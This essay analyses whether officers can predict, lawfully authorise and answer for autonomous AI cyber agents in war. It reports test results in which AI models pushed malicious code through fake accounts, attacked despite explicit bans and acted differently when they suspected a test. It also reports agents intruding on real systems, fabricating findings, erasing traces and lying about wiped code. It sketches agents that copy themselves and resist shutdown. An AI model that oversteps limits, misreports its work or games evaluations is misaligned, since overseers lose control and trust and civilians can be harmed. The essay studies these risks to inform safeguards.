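| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Usual stated reason for stopping |
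|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
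| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved a lot after Mythos 5. OpenAI's got worse, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so great skill at breaking into networks evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly stopped when it got stuck. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have continued.

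The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret. In only 2% of its runs on the challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that somebody was testing its conduct. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. They may have behaved better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they guessed what the test was for. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

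Both explanations could be partly true. But if guessing accounts for much of the change, the good behaviour could disappear in a real operation, where nothing looks like a test.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues would still count such behaviour as important evidence, because models have also mistaken real people for simulated ones.

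The problem seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Researchers examined the model's internal workings and judged that in 43% of the audits, it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. To predict a model's behaviour, cheema argues, we need to know how much this belief changes it and in which direction, and Anthropic published little about either. A model that often recognised tests but acted the same way regardless would be no harder to predict.

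### From tests to wars

AISI's July tests are a better guide to how agents would behave in war than in office work. The filters were off, as they would be on an offensive agent, and the agents worked for hours on a hard task without a person watching each step. AISI (2026) argues that its findings matter outside testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

A military operation would differ from AISI's exercise in other ways. A competent army would presumably set its agent fuller limits, and it might also train its own model. The exercise came with a list of what was out of bounds, but its instructions did not specifically rule out tricking people. A hacking challenge is also a designed puzzle, so an agent has some reason to treat odd details as clues. An agent might mistake an enemy's data centre for such a puzzle. OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its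 internal traffic that models mistook real work for a simulation. An agent that made this mistake in the rail case might treat the hospital's records as fake.

The biggest difference may be that an offensive agent's ordinary work consists of things a civilian model should refuse to do. In AISI's simulations, most of the models that held back did so because attacking an outsider was wrong or out of bounds. A military agent has to break into outsiders' computers, use stolen passwords and hide what it is doing. Its developers would have to remove much of the model's reluctance to do these things, then rely on whatever was left to protect the hospital. No public test shows whether a model can learn that it may attack the technician's laptop but not the hospital's storage.

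Agents have also intruded on real systems outside AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The cases occurred during tests built by an outside partner, which told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the search provides little evidence of how often a hacking agent accesses systems it shouldn't.

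In a war, an accidental intrusion could be dangerous even if it did no damage. If an army's agent strayed into a hospital's system, the other side might well assume the army had attacked the hospital deliberately.

### When the reports are wrong

An officer who has used an agent before will judge the next operation partly by the agent's report on the last one. This is risky because agents sometimes misreport their work. Claude fabricated some of its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, and Mythos 5 removed traces of what it had done when somebody challenged it. In 2025, Business Insider reported that a programming agent from the software company Replit had wiped a company's code base during a test run and lied about it.

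An agent can give a false report without trying to deceive anyone. If it has persuaded itself that a stranger's computer is part of the exercise, it will report that it stayed in bounds. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such self-persuasion also weakens automatic monitoring. They note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. An officer therefore needs records that the agent did not write, such as logs from the machines it used.

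The network's defenders can make prediction harder still by planting false information for the agent to find.

### Losing control altogether

Some researchers fear that operators could permanently lose control of highly autonomous agents that can run an attack for weeks or months by themselves, at the level of a professional criminal gang. They describe three ways this might happen. The agent's goals could drift from its operators' intentions so that, for example, a program built to disrupt a military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. An enemy could seize the agent's command channel and turn the agent against its operators. Or several agents, each working as designed, could interfere with one another in overlapping networks and cause unintended outages.

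In the most serious version, the agent keeps itself running. It would have to pay for or steal computers to run on, copy itself faster than defenders removed it, and resist its makers' efforts to switch it off. It would also have to keep pursuing the same harmful goal while its circumstances and memory changed. Early agents would probably fail at one of these tasks and die out. The researchers who describe the scenario call it speculative, and nothing in the AISI incident comes close to it. Mythos 5 did not try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's other systems.

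Some parts of this scenario are less remote. In July, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. ECHOTRIBBLE's planned agents would copy themselves onto other devices. An army that fields such agents should at least be able to say how many copies exist and when the last one will stop. Stuxnet's makers put an end date in its code for much the same reason.

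In the rail case, the agent could lock the hospital out of its records even if it went wrong for only one night and then deleted itself as designed. Focusing on permanently rogue agents would therefore distract the officer from this risk.

### What would make an agent predictable enough

This evidence doesn't prove that agents are unpredictable in principle. A defender of target-only authorization can reply that the officer needs confidence that the agent will stay within certain limits, not foresight of every step. Soldiers already trust many things whose inner workings they can't follow, including other soldiers. The July tests had no specific rule against tricking people, and when the researchers added a plain prohibition to the replay, it stopped most of the attacks. Several newer models hardly ever went out of bounds. On this argument, an officer could know enough if the agent were properly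 tested and the order restricted where it may go.

AISI drew a similar lesson and adopted safeguards that do not rely on the agent's good behaviour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and redesigned the tests. It was able to resume most of them by the start of October. But AISI owns the network in which its agents run, so it can block a connection or shut the system down. An army has no such power over an enemy's data centre, so its limits have to be deployed with the agent, and some of them depend on the agent recognizing what it has found.

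The reply is reasonable, but it depends on test evidence, and it is easy to underestimate how much is needed. If an agent never breaks its limits in n independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, so its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 1%. The upper bound is actually higher, because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each and so were not fully independent. At a 1% failure rate, an army that launched 100 operations would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. To show a rate below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

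In some of those runs, the quickest way to the target should also lead through the network of a hospital or a neutral company, since an agent that has never had a prohibited shortcut available hasn't shown that it can avoid one. People other than the developers should build the test networks and include situations that the developers did not train the agent for. Testers would have to measure whether the agent behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test, perhaps by comparing runs in which its output mentions that possibility with runs in which it doesn't. They would have to count violations using independent logs rather than the agent's own account, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed in any important way. Results from real operations would be better evidence than any simulation, provided that somebody recorded the failures as carefully as the successes.

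The officer doesn't need to read all this, any more than an artillery officer studies ballistics before each shot. A short summary would be enough if it showed how often the agent left its permitted machines in tests on similar networks under similar orders, and what it did when it left. After reading that summary, the officer who signs the revised order, with its listed machines and 24-hour halt, could reasonably claim to have predicted what the agent would do. The officer who wrote "neutralize" could not, however well the agent had been tested, because that order sets no limits on what the agent may do.

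## Who judges whether civilian harm is proportionate

An officer who can predict what the agent will do must still decide whether the risk to civilians is acceptable. Suppose testers report that the agent often passes through equipment the hospital uses and sometimes crashes that equipment. Somebody has to judge whether stopping the trains is worth the risk to the hospital. The laws of war require this judgement before every attack, but under target-only authorization it is unclear who makes it.

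### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the treaty's proportionality rule also binds states as customary law, according to *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The principle of distinction requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if its "destruction, capture or neutralization" would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The rail server qualifies because of its use. The officer's word "neutralize" echoes the treaty, but the treaty uses the term to help define a lawful target, not to set how much harm an attacker may do in the process.

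The shared storage equipment may also be a lawful target, since it holds the army's timetable. An agent could correctly identify it as one and still not be allowed to lock it, because the loss to the hospital also counts.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm here means death, injury, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect effects and damage to the systems an operation passes through, so damage to the technician's laptop and the company's console counts. Only military advantage can be weighed against this harm, which excludes lowering the population's morale and speculative benefits.

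The protocol also requires precautions. Under target-only authorization, the officer and the agent divide these duties between them:

| Duty | The question in the rail case | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is a military objective | Does this server schedule troop trains? | The officer |
| Among targets of similar value, choose the least dangerous to civilians | Would another target delay the trains with less risk? | The officer |
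| Choose means and methods that limit civilian harm | Which route, which exploit, which effect? | The agent |
| Refrain if the expected harm would be excessive | Is the risk to the hospital worth the delay? | Unclear |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful | What happens when the agent finds the shared storage? | The agent, if anyone |

The fourth question, whether the civilian harm is proportionate, is hard to assign because answering it takes facts from both the officer and the agent. The officer knows the military value of a day's delay, perhaps because an offensive starts in the morning. The agent finds out which machines the hospital depends on. If the agent keeps radio silence, the officer never learns about them, and an agent ordered only to "neutralize" the target doesn't know what the delay is worth.

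The duty to cancel an attack applies "if it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but the protocol does not specify to whom. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies the duties to those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. In an air raid that includes the pilot, who may see a bus on the bridge, but in the data centre only the agent can notice anything. If the duty depended on what a person happened to know, an army could escape it by building agents that never report back. It makes more sense to read the rule as requiring the army either to keep a person informed, where that is feasible, or to build an agent that can recognize disproportionate civilian harm and stop.

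### When a cyber operation is an attack

Proportionality applies only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Most lawyers judge whether a cyber operation is violent by its effects rather than by the act of typing a command. Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Nayak and colleagues point out that the group could not agree on whether an operation that stops a system working without physically damaging it also qualifies.

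Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* collects their published positions. Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage. France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand and several others accept that disabling a system can be enough, as does the ICRC. For France, a temporary or reversible effect counts only if the enemy has to do something to restore the system, such as repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Costa Rica goes further and counts even reversible encryption by ransomware. The United States listed relevant factors in 2016, including the nature and scope of the effects, without clearly choosing a side.

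Suppose the agent halts the scheduling program, which restarts by itself a day later. Israel would not call this an attack unless the halt could foreseeably cause a physical effect, such as a collision. France would probably agree, because the enemy would have nothing to repair. Costa Rica would call it an attack. If the agent erased the server's data instead, France too would probably call it an attack. If the agent locked the shared storage and patients could foreseeably die as a result, nearly every government would have to call it an attack.

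The officer who wrote "neutralize" therefore doesn't know whether the order is for an attack, which depends on the effect the agent picks.

Israel argues that the law has always required physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, and that nobody classed radio jamming or economic sanctions as attacks. Ireland replies that on this reading an operation could shut down a civilian electricity or banking network without breaking the rules that protect civilians. Israel's historical argument is stronger, but its reading would protect hospitals poorly. If a hospital lost every patient's records for a week, the loss would not count as harm unless an injury was foreseeable.

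### Espionage and other operations below the threshold

Most of what an agent does on its way to the server does not count as an attack under any view. Neither Germany nor Costa Rica counts breaking into a network and copying data as an attack. An officer who authorizes an agent only to read the timetable need not weigh the operation against civilian harm if nobody would expect the reading to break anything. If the agent is likely to crash a hospital machine in the process, the operation may be an attack.

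The protocol does not ban spying, but a member of the armed forces whom the enemy catches spying loses the right to prisoner-of-war status, with exceptions that include those in uniform. This rule has little effect on an operator who works from a desk at home, and none on software. Samuli Haataja explains in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that international law largely does not address espionage in peacetime. France and Iran are unusual in suggesting that any unauthorized entry into their systems violates their sovereignty.

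Other rules of war still apply to operations below the threshold of an attack. Armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The United States accepts that an operation short of an attack needs a pressing military reason if it seizes or destroys enemy property. The protocol's basic rule also requires armies to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. Read literally, that might forbid the agent from breaking into the technician's laptop at all. Israel applies the targeting rules only to attacks, and on that view they would bar the agent from damaging the laptop but not from using it as a way in.

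An army might reasonably let a junior officer approve an operation to copy files without a lawyer weighing the harm to civilians. But if the approval names only the server, and not what the agent may do there, the agent can turn a spying operation into an attack whose harm to civilians nobody has assessed.

### Three ways to stop the trains

Even after the officer names a target, the agent's choice of method can greatly change the risk to civilians, as this example with invented numbers shows. Six troop trains are due to leave during the day that the officer wants to disrupt. The agent can go directly from the company's console to the rail server and halt the scheduling program. This works 70% of the time, with a 1% chance of disturbing the storage and cutting off the hospital's records for two hours. The agent can instead go through the host, the computer that runs the shared storage. This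 works 95% of the time because it bypasses the server's own defences, but it has a 10% chance of crashing the host and cutting off the hospital's records for 12 hours. The agent can also lock the storage, which works 99% of the time but always cuts off the hospital's records for a full day.

Suppose that in each hour without records, the hospital treats 40 patients whose records it needs, and one in 200 of them suffers a serious injury as a result, such as a reaction to the wrong drug. That comes to 0.2 injuries an hour, so:

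expected injuries = chance of an outage × its length in hours × 0.2

| What the agent does | Trains delayed, on average | Expected outage | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct route | 4.2 | 0.02 hours | 0.004 |
| Goes through the host | 5.7 | 1.2 hours | 0.24 |
| Locks the storage | 5.9 | 24 hours | 4.8 |

The officer's order permits all three, so the signature cannot show whether the officer accepted 0.004 injuries or 4.8, or never thought about the hospital.

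Proportionality compares the whole harm of an attack with its whole advantage. An officer might reasonably accept 0.24 expected injuries to delay 5.7 trains on that test. The duty to limit harm also requires comparing the methods. Going through the host delays 1.5 more trains than the direct route and causes about 0.24 more injuries, or roughly one injury for every six extra trains delayed. If the direct route would serve the army's purpose nearly as well, going through the host could be unlawful even though the harm is not excessive.

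Locking the storage delays only 0.2 more trains than going through the host, but injures between four and five more people. Few commanders would defend that choice, but an agent that considered only its chance of success would make it, because the order gives it no reason not to.

The figure of 0.24 serious injuries is an average that accounts for the 10% chance of a crash. If the host does crash, the hospital can expect 2.4. Lawyers could also argue about whether an attack "may be expected to cause" a harm with only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The ICRC's test is what a reasonable commander could foresee, using all the information reasonably available, including technical advice. An officer whose own engineers put the risk at 10% could hardly claim that the crash was unforeseeable.

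No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive. Nayak and colleagues include a minimum ratio of military advantage to civilian harm in their model of human control and set it at 15, but acknowledge that no court has adopted that figure. An agent could apply such a ratio in milliseconds, but somebody must first make the judgement that the proportionality rule requires, such as how many delayed trains are equivalent to one injured patient.

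### When approving the target is enough

The officer can make that judgement before launch by considering the worst outcome the order allows. Suppose the order forbids locking the storage but permits the other two methods. On average, each would cause at most 0.24 injuries and delay at least 4.2 trains. If the officer decides that 0.24 expected injuries would not be excessive even if the attack delayed only 4.2 trains, that decision covers both methods. The agent can then choose between them without anyone having to weigh the harm again.

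The same reasoning works for any number of permitted routes. If the greatest expected harm on any route would be acceptable in return for the smallest expected advantage on any route, every route is proportionate. This is stricter than the law requires, since the most harmful route may also be the most effective, but it lets a person make the judgement once, in advance. To meet the duty to limit harm, the officer should also tell the agent to try the direct route first.

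The officer's decision holds only if the agent stays within its limits. If the agent breaks them and locks the storage in 1% of operations, the expected harm of the host route rises from 0.24 to about 0.29 injuries. In the AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 attacked in 12% of trials despite an explicit ban. At that rate, the expected harm would be 0.79 injuries, more than three times what the officer accepted.

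The officer also needs to know which routes are permitted and roughly how risky each one is. The officer can know this under the revised order, which lists the machines, but not under the original.

Estimates of the civilian harm a cyber operation might cause are hard to find. No public table shows, for example, how often an exploit crashes a storage host. Some states publish an outline of how they estimate collateral damage, but the ICRC notes that they tend not to publish the details, especially for cyber operations. It advises states to adapt the methods they already use for bombs and shells.

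### NotPetya

The length of an outage may be the hardest number to estimate. NotPetya, the self-spreading program that struck Ukrainian companies in June 2017, also reached Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), staff could not access patient histories, examination files or laboratory records. The systems for cardiology, radiology, surgery and nuclear medicine were down for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. The department called this a threat to public health and safety but did not mention any deaths.

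A week is 14 times as long as the 12 hours assumed for the host route, so that change alone raises the expected harm from 0.24 serious injuries to about 3.4.

The program could harm Heritage Valley without anyone choosing it as a target. It probably reached the health system through Nuance, a software supplier that was also a victim, as TechTarget reported. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), lists about 80 affected medical facilities at Heritage Valley. It puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, the delivery company TNT Express and an American drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion. It accuses six Russian military intelligence officers of supporting their government's efforts to destabilize Ukraine and others "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". No court has tested these charges, which concern computer crime, not the laws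 of war.

If a court had applied the laws of war, it might not have needed to consider proportionality. The protocol separately bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A program that copies itself into any network it can reach and cannot be called back fits that description well, even if the intended target in Kyiv was lawful.

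Even a more selective AI agent could produce a similar result if it copied itself widely or broke a supplier that many hospitals use.

### Judging in advance or inside the network

Haataja gives the best legal argument for deciding everything beforehand. He regards autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they activate a system, and argues that the law is concerned mainly with effects, not the technical means of producing them. States often build an offensive cyber tool for one operation, so they generally know its effects in advance and can design it to be lawful. His main example is Stuxnet, whose makers knew the machines at Natanz in detail. On this view, an officer who approves a target and such a tool has already approved the consequences.

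The paper is about when states may use force and when they violate each other's sovereignty, but its reasoning also applies to proportionality in attacks, since an officer who knows the effects can weigh them.

Haataja does not extend this confidence to every agent, though. He warns that AI-enabled tools are more likely to behave unpredictably and cause unintended effects, particularly when operators set a goal and let the tool choose the method. He is also much more worried about automatic "hack-backs", in which software traces an intruder and strikes back, because the software would have to make complicated legal and factual assessments on the spot. An agent that discovers a hospital's records halfway through an intrusion has to make similar assessments. Although it is used offensively, like Stuxnet, it has to assess facts it encounters only during the operation, as a hack-back system would.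 The Australian Army Research Centre paper therefore supports target-only authorization for a purpose-built tool in a well-mapped network, and gives reasons to doubt it elsewhere.

Others expect someone to judge the harm at the last moment. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who said of drones that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". He argued that somebody has to struggle with the ambiguity of a situation. Under target-only authorization, the last person in the chain is the officer who signs the order, possibly hours before the agent finds the shared storage, and much of the ambiguity in the rail case appears only after launch.

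DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop talking about humans "in" or "on" the loop and aim for meaningful human control, which people could exercise by various means and at different stages. He does not insist that a person make the final decision, so his approach would allow someone to judge proportionality earlier, as long as they genuinely make that judgement.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whether a person can judge proportionality in advance depends on whether the important facts are available by then. Many of the facts about the rail server were. Analysts could have found the hospital in the data centre's list of customers, and an engineer could have explained what shared storage means. An officer who didn't ask has not done "everything feasible", whatever happens later in the network. For facts that nobody could have learned beforehand, the army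 needs either a person who can still intervene or an agent that stops.

### The agent as judge

A third possibility is to let the agent weigh the harm itself. Whether the law allows this is separate from whether the agent would do it well.

The protocol does not state that a human must assess proportionality. But it gives the duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC's reasonable commander is "a person trained and experienced in the military art". These rules were written for people, though in 1977 nobody had reason to exclude language models explicitly. A defender of autonomous agents can argue that commanders already rely on software to estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, and that the result is what matters legally.

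That argument is sound for estimates. An agent may calculate that going through the host carries a 10% risk, just as a targeting program calculates a blast. Deciding that the risk is worth taking is different, because someone must set a value on an injured patient. An officer can do that in advance, for instance by ordering the agent to stop if the risk of a hospital outage exceeds 1%. The agent then applies a person's judgement. If the order sets no such limit, the agent supplies the value itself, and it is hard to see who has "decided" in the sense the protocol requires. This is the safer reading of the law, but it is not settled.

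Human judgment is not a high standard to meet. An agent could compare hundreds of routes in the time a tired officer takes to read about one, and it would not forget the hospital under pressure from a general. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents may reduce the errors humans make under stress. They cite research on high-risk work, led by one of them, Hauptman, which found that AI does not always need a human in the loop to act in the spirit of the laws of war. But they also worry that if no human is reasoning about these principles, it is unclear what assures compliance.

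But an officer planning the operation the day before is not under that kind of stress, so the fair comparison is with a careful planner who can consult a lawyer and an engineer. In July, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that its attack would hurt a real person, and went on attacking, which suggests that recognizing harm is not the main difficulty. A useful trial would give officers and agents the same simulated networks, have independent lawyers assess their choices, and score the agents on what they did rather than what they said they would do.

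Winning such a trial would not by itself entitle agents to decide alone, but it might mean that officers have to consult them. The protocol requires "all feasible precautions" in choosing methods, and an army with a better way of estimating civilian harm would struggle to explain why it had not used it.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes its methods

Lawyers are supposed to examine a weapon long before any officer orders its use. Article 36 of the protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The Tallinn Manual's Rule 110 applies the same idea to cyber weapons. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some may have done so in secret.

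Unlike a missile, an agent may write a new exploit during an operation. If that exploit is a new "means of warfare", lawyers would have to review it before the agent used it, which is impossible if the agent is out of contact. If it isn't, a single review of the agent could cover methods that did not exist when the lawyers approved it.

The workable approach is to review what the agent is able and allowed to do, rather than each action it might invent. Lawyers would examine its tools, the limits its software enforces, the kinds of effect it can produce, and test results showing how often it breaks its instructions. They would have to repeat the review when engineers replaced the model, gave the agent new tools or loosened its limits. The agent should fail the review if nobody can show that its effects stay within any bounds, because the protocol forbids methods whose effects an attacker cannot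 limit.

Nayak and colleagues would make such reviews compulsory for autonomous cyber weapons. The review panel would include at least one independent expert on AI governance and one on the laws of war, and the state would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. Armies will resist giving outsiders details of a weapon that depends on surprise. The independent experts could be useful even if the findings stayed secret, because developers have trouble imagining how their own agent might go wrong.

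The words "in some or all circumstances" could help the officer most, because they let a review approve a weapon for some uses and not others. Lawyers could approve the agent for isolated military networks, but allow it in shared data centres only after analysts have mapped them and a commander has listed the machines it may touch. Under that condition, the officer in the rail case could not lawfully have sent an order that said only "neutralize".

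## Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose the officer sends that order anyway. The agent locks the shared storage, the hospital works without its records for a day, and several patients are seriously injured. Asking who is responsible could then mean four things.

| Question | What somebody must show | The rail case |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The act was the state's and broke an international obligation | Likely, because the officer took few precautions |
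| Individual criminal guilt | A person acted with the intent or knowledge that the crime requires | Doubtful, if the officer did not know about the hospital |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed crimes that their superior should have prevented or punished | Very doubtful, because software cannot commit a crime |
| Moral blame | A person should have acted differently, and could have | Strong, because one question to an analyst would have revealed the hospital |

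State liability, criminal guilt and moral blame don't always go together. A state may owe compensation even though nobody committed a crime, and an officer may deserve blame for carelessness that no court would punish.

### What the state answers for

State responsibility is the easiest to establish. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers, set out the main rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do is an act of the state. An army is an organ, so its acts are the state's whether a soldier typed the command or an agent generated it. Nayak and colleagues conclude that autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals but not that of states.

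Under Article 7, a state is also responsible when its organs exceed their authority or ignore their instructions, so it answers for soldiers who loot against orders. It would be odd if a state could escape responsibility because a program broke the rules instead of a soldier. The state might plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance with the law impossible. Article 23 rules out that plea if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk. A state that launches an agent with a known failure rate has surely assumed the risk of failure.

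Nayak and colleagues would write into a treaty that a state is responsible for such agents unless it shows that the agent's score for human control was high enough at launch and that the harm came from an action outside the agent's programmed limits. This would reward careful armies, but it would also give them a defence that they don't have when a soldier disobeys orders.

The state must also have broken an obligation. The duties to weigh civilian harm and take precautions depend on what an attacker could foresee, and the officer who wrote "neutralize" hardly tried to foresee anything. If the army had mapped the data centre, tested the agent and set tight limits, and the agent had locked the storage anyway, the army might have broken no rule, in which case the state would owe the hospital nothing.

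Enforcement is much harder. The hospital's government would first have to prove who sent an agent that may have deleted itself. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations attributed to states. The technical evidence of who was behind them was fairly strong, but there were almost no legal consequences or compensation.

### Private hackers and the contras

States also work through private hackers, who are not state organs. Under Article 8, the hackers' acts count as the state's if they follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. Suppose the army gave the agent to a criminal gang, named the rail server as the target and left the rest to them. The attack on the server would be the state's act, because the gang was following instructions. Whether the state also answers for the locked storage depends on how much control it had over that part of the operation.

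The leading case concerns the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice (ICJ 1986) found that the United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organized the main contra force. But the court rejected Nicaragua's argument that the contras' alleged kidnappings, torture and killings of civilians were therefore American acts. It held that American involvement was not enough, even if it extended to "the selection of its military or paramilitary targets" and the planning of the whole operation. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

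This may bear on target-only authorization, because the judges distinguished choosing a target from controlling how others attack it. An officer who only names a server has done less than the United States did for the contras. But the court was deciding whether a state answers for independent fighters, not how closely people must control a weapon. An army's own agent falls under Article 4, where the effective control test does not apply.

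The contras also made their own decisions, and they kept fighting when American military aid lapsed in 1984. The court held that they "remain responsible for their acts", so somebody was left to answer for those acts even though the United States did not. If a state could disown a software agent on the same grounds, nobody would be left to answer for what the agent did.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard, requiring only "overall control" of an armed group, which includes helping to plan and supervise its operations. The International Law Commission thought the tribunal was dealing with a different legal question, and the ICJ kept its own test in a later case.

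The court did hold the United States responsible for its own instructions. In 1983 the CIA had given the contras a manual that advised them to "neutralize" selected judges and police officials. A congressional committee examined whether this broke a presidential ban on assassination and attributed the manual to negligence, since officials up the chain of command had never read it or did not know it existed. The court held that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by distributing the manual. The ruling had little practical effect. The United States boycotted that stage of the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation.

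### Crimes and commanders

Criminal courts consider what the accused knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. (The United States has not joined the court.) An officer who never asked who else used the data centre did not know about the hospital, and so may avoid prosecution even though it was careless to give the order without asking.

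In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held, in the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. An officer who launched the agent despite having read a warning about shared storage might be reckless, but one who forgot to ask would not be. National military law can punish even neglect. American officers can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty, though the penalties are far lighter than for a war crime.

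Under command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if forces under their control commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. Nayak and colleagues note that a treaty on state responsibility would leave such prosecutions open. That is true, but the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an agent has no guilty mind for a court to judge. The doctrine could still apply to a general who ignores officers who recklessly launch agents.

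A commander who learns that the agent locked a hospital's storage, and then sends it out again with the same order, can no longer plead ignorance. A prosecutor could charge that commander with ordering the attack, without relying on command responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worried about responsibility for machines before anyone built a capable cyber agent. In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the argument its usual form:

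1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. Nobody is therefore fairly responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who could take the blame. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commanding officer did not order it and could not foresee it. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow believed a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

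The argument doesn't depend on whether a cyber agent "learns" in Matthias's sense. It needs only an agent whose plan the officer cannot predict.

The premise about fairness is weaker. People who knowingly release something unpredictable are responsible for releasing it. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but many legal systems make the owner pay damages anyway. Similarly, it is enough for the officer to have known that an agent with an order this vague might do something like lock this hospital's storage, even if the officer did not foresee that particular act.

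Wood, who defends weapons that nobody can call back, gives a more everyday example. A man sets a smart thermostat in the morning, and it later cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater. A colleague with a medical condition arrives for a meeting and may fall ill. The man had control of the thermostat throughout, and he failed his colleague by forgetting him. The officer who forgot to ask about the hospital is in a similar position.

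The example is less helpful where the user could not have known what would happen. A thermostat can only make a room warmer or colder, so its owner can easily foresee the consequences. An agent can invent a method that neither the officer nor the developers considered. The reply to Matthias covers that case too, if the officer knew such surprises were possible. It fails if the developers' tests showed frequent violations and nobody told the officer. Responsibility then moves to whoever withheld the results or approved the agent despite them.

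Suppose a careful officer set tight limits in the order, the army had tested the agent thoroughly, and the one-in-a-thousand failure still happened. This looks more like an accident than the responsibility gap Sparrow would presumably call it. Armies already cause accidents with ordinary weapons without anyone deserving punishment. Treating the failure as an accident answers the philosophical argument fairly well, but it does nothing for the injured patients.

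Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, proposed a remedy for them in 2016. She argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate the laws of war without anyone having the intent that a war crime requires. Domestic law deals with comparable harms through torts, civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Crootof called for "war torts", which would make states pay for such violations. In 2022 she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would cover the careful officer's accident.

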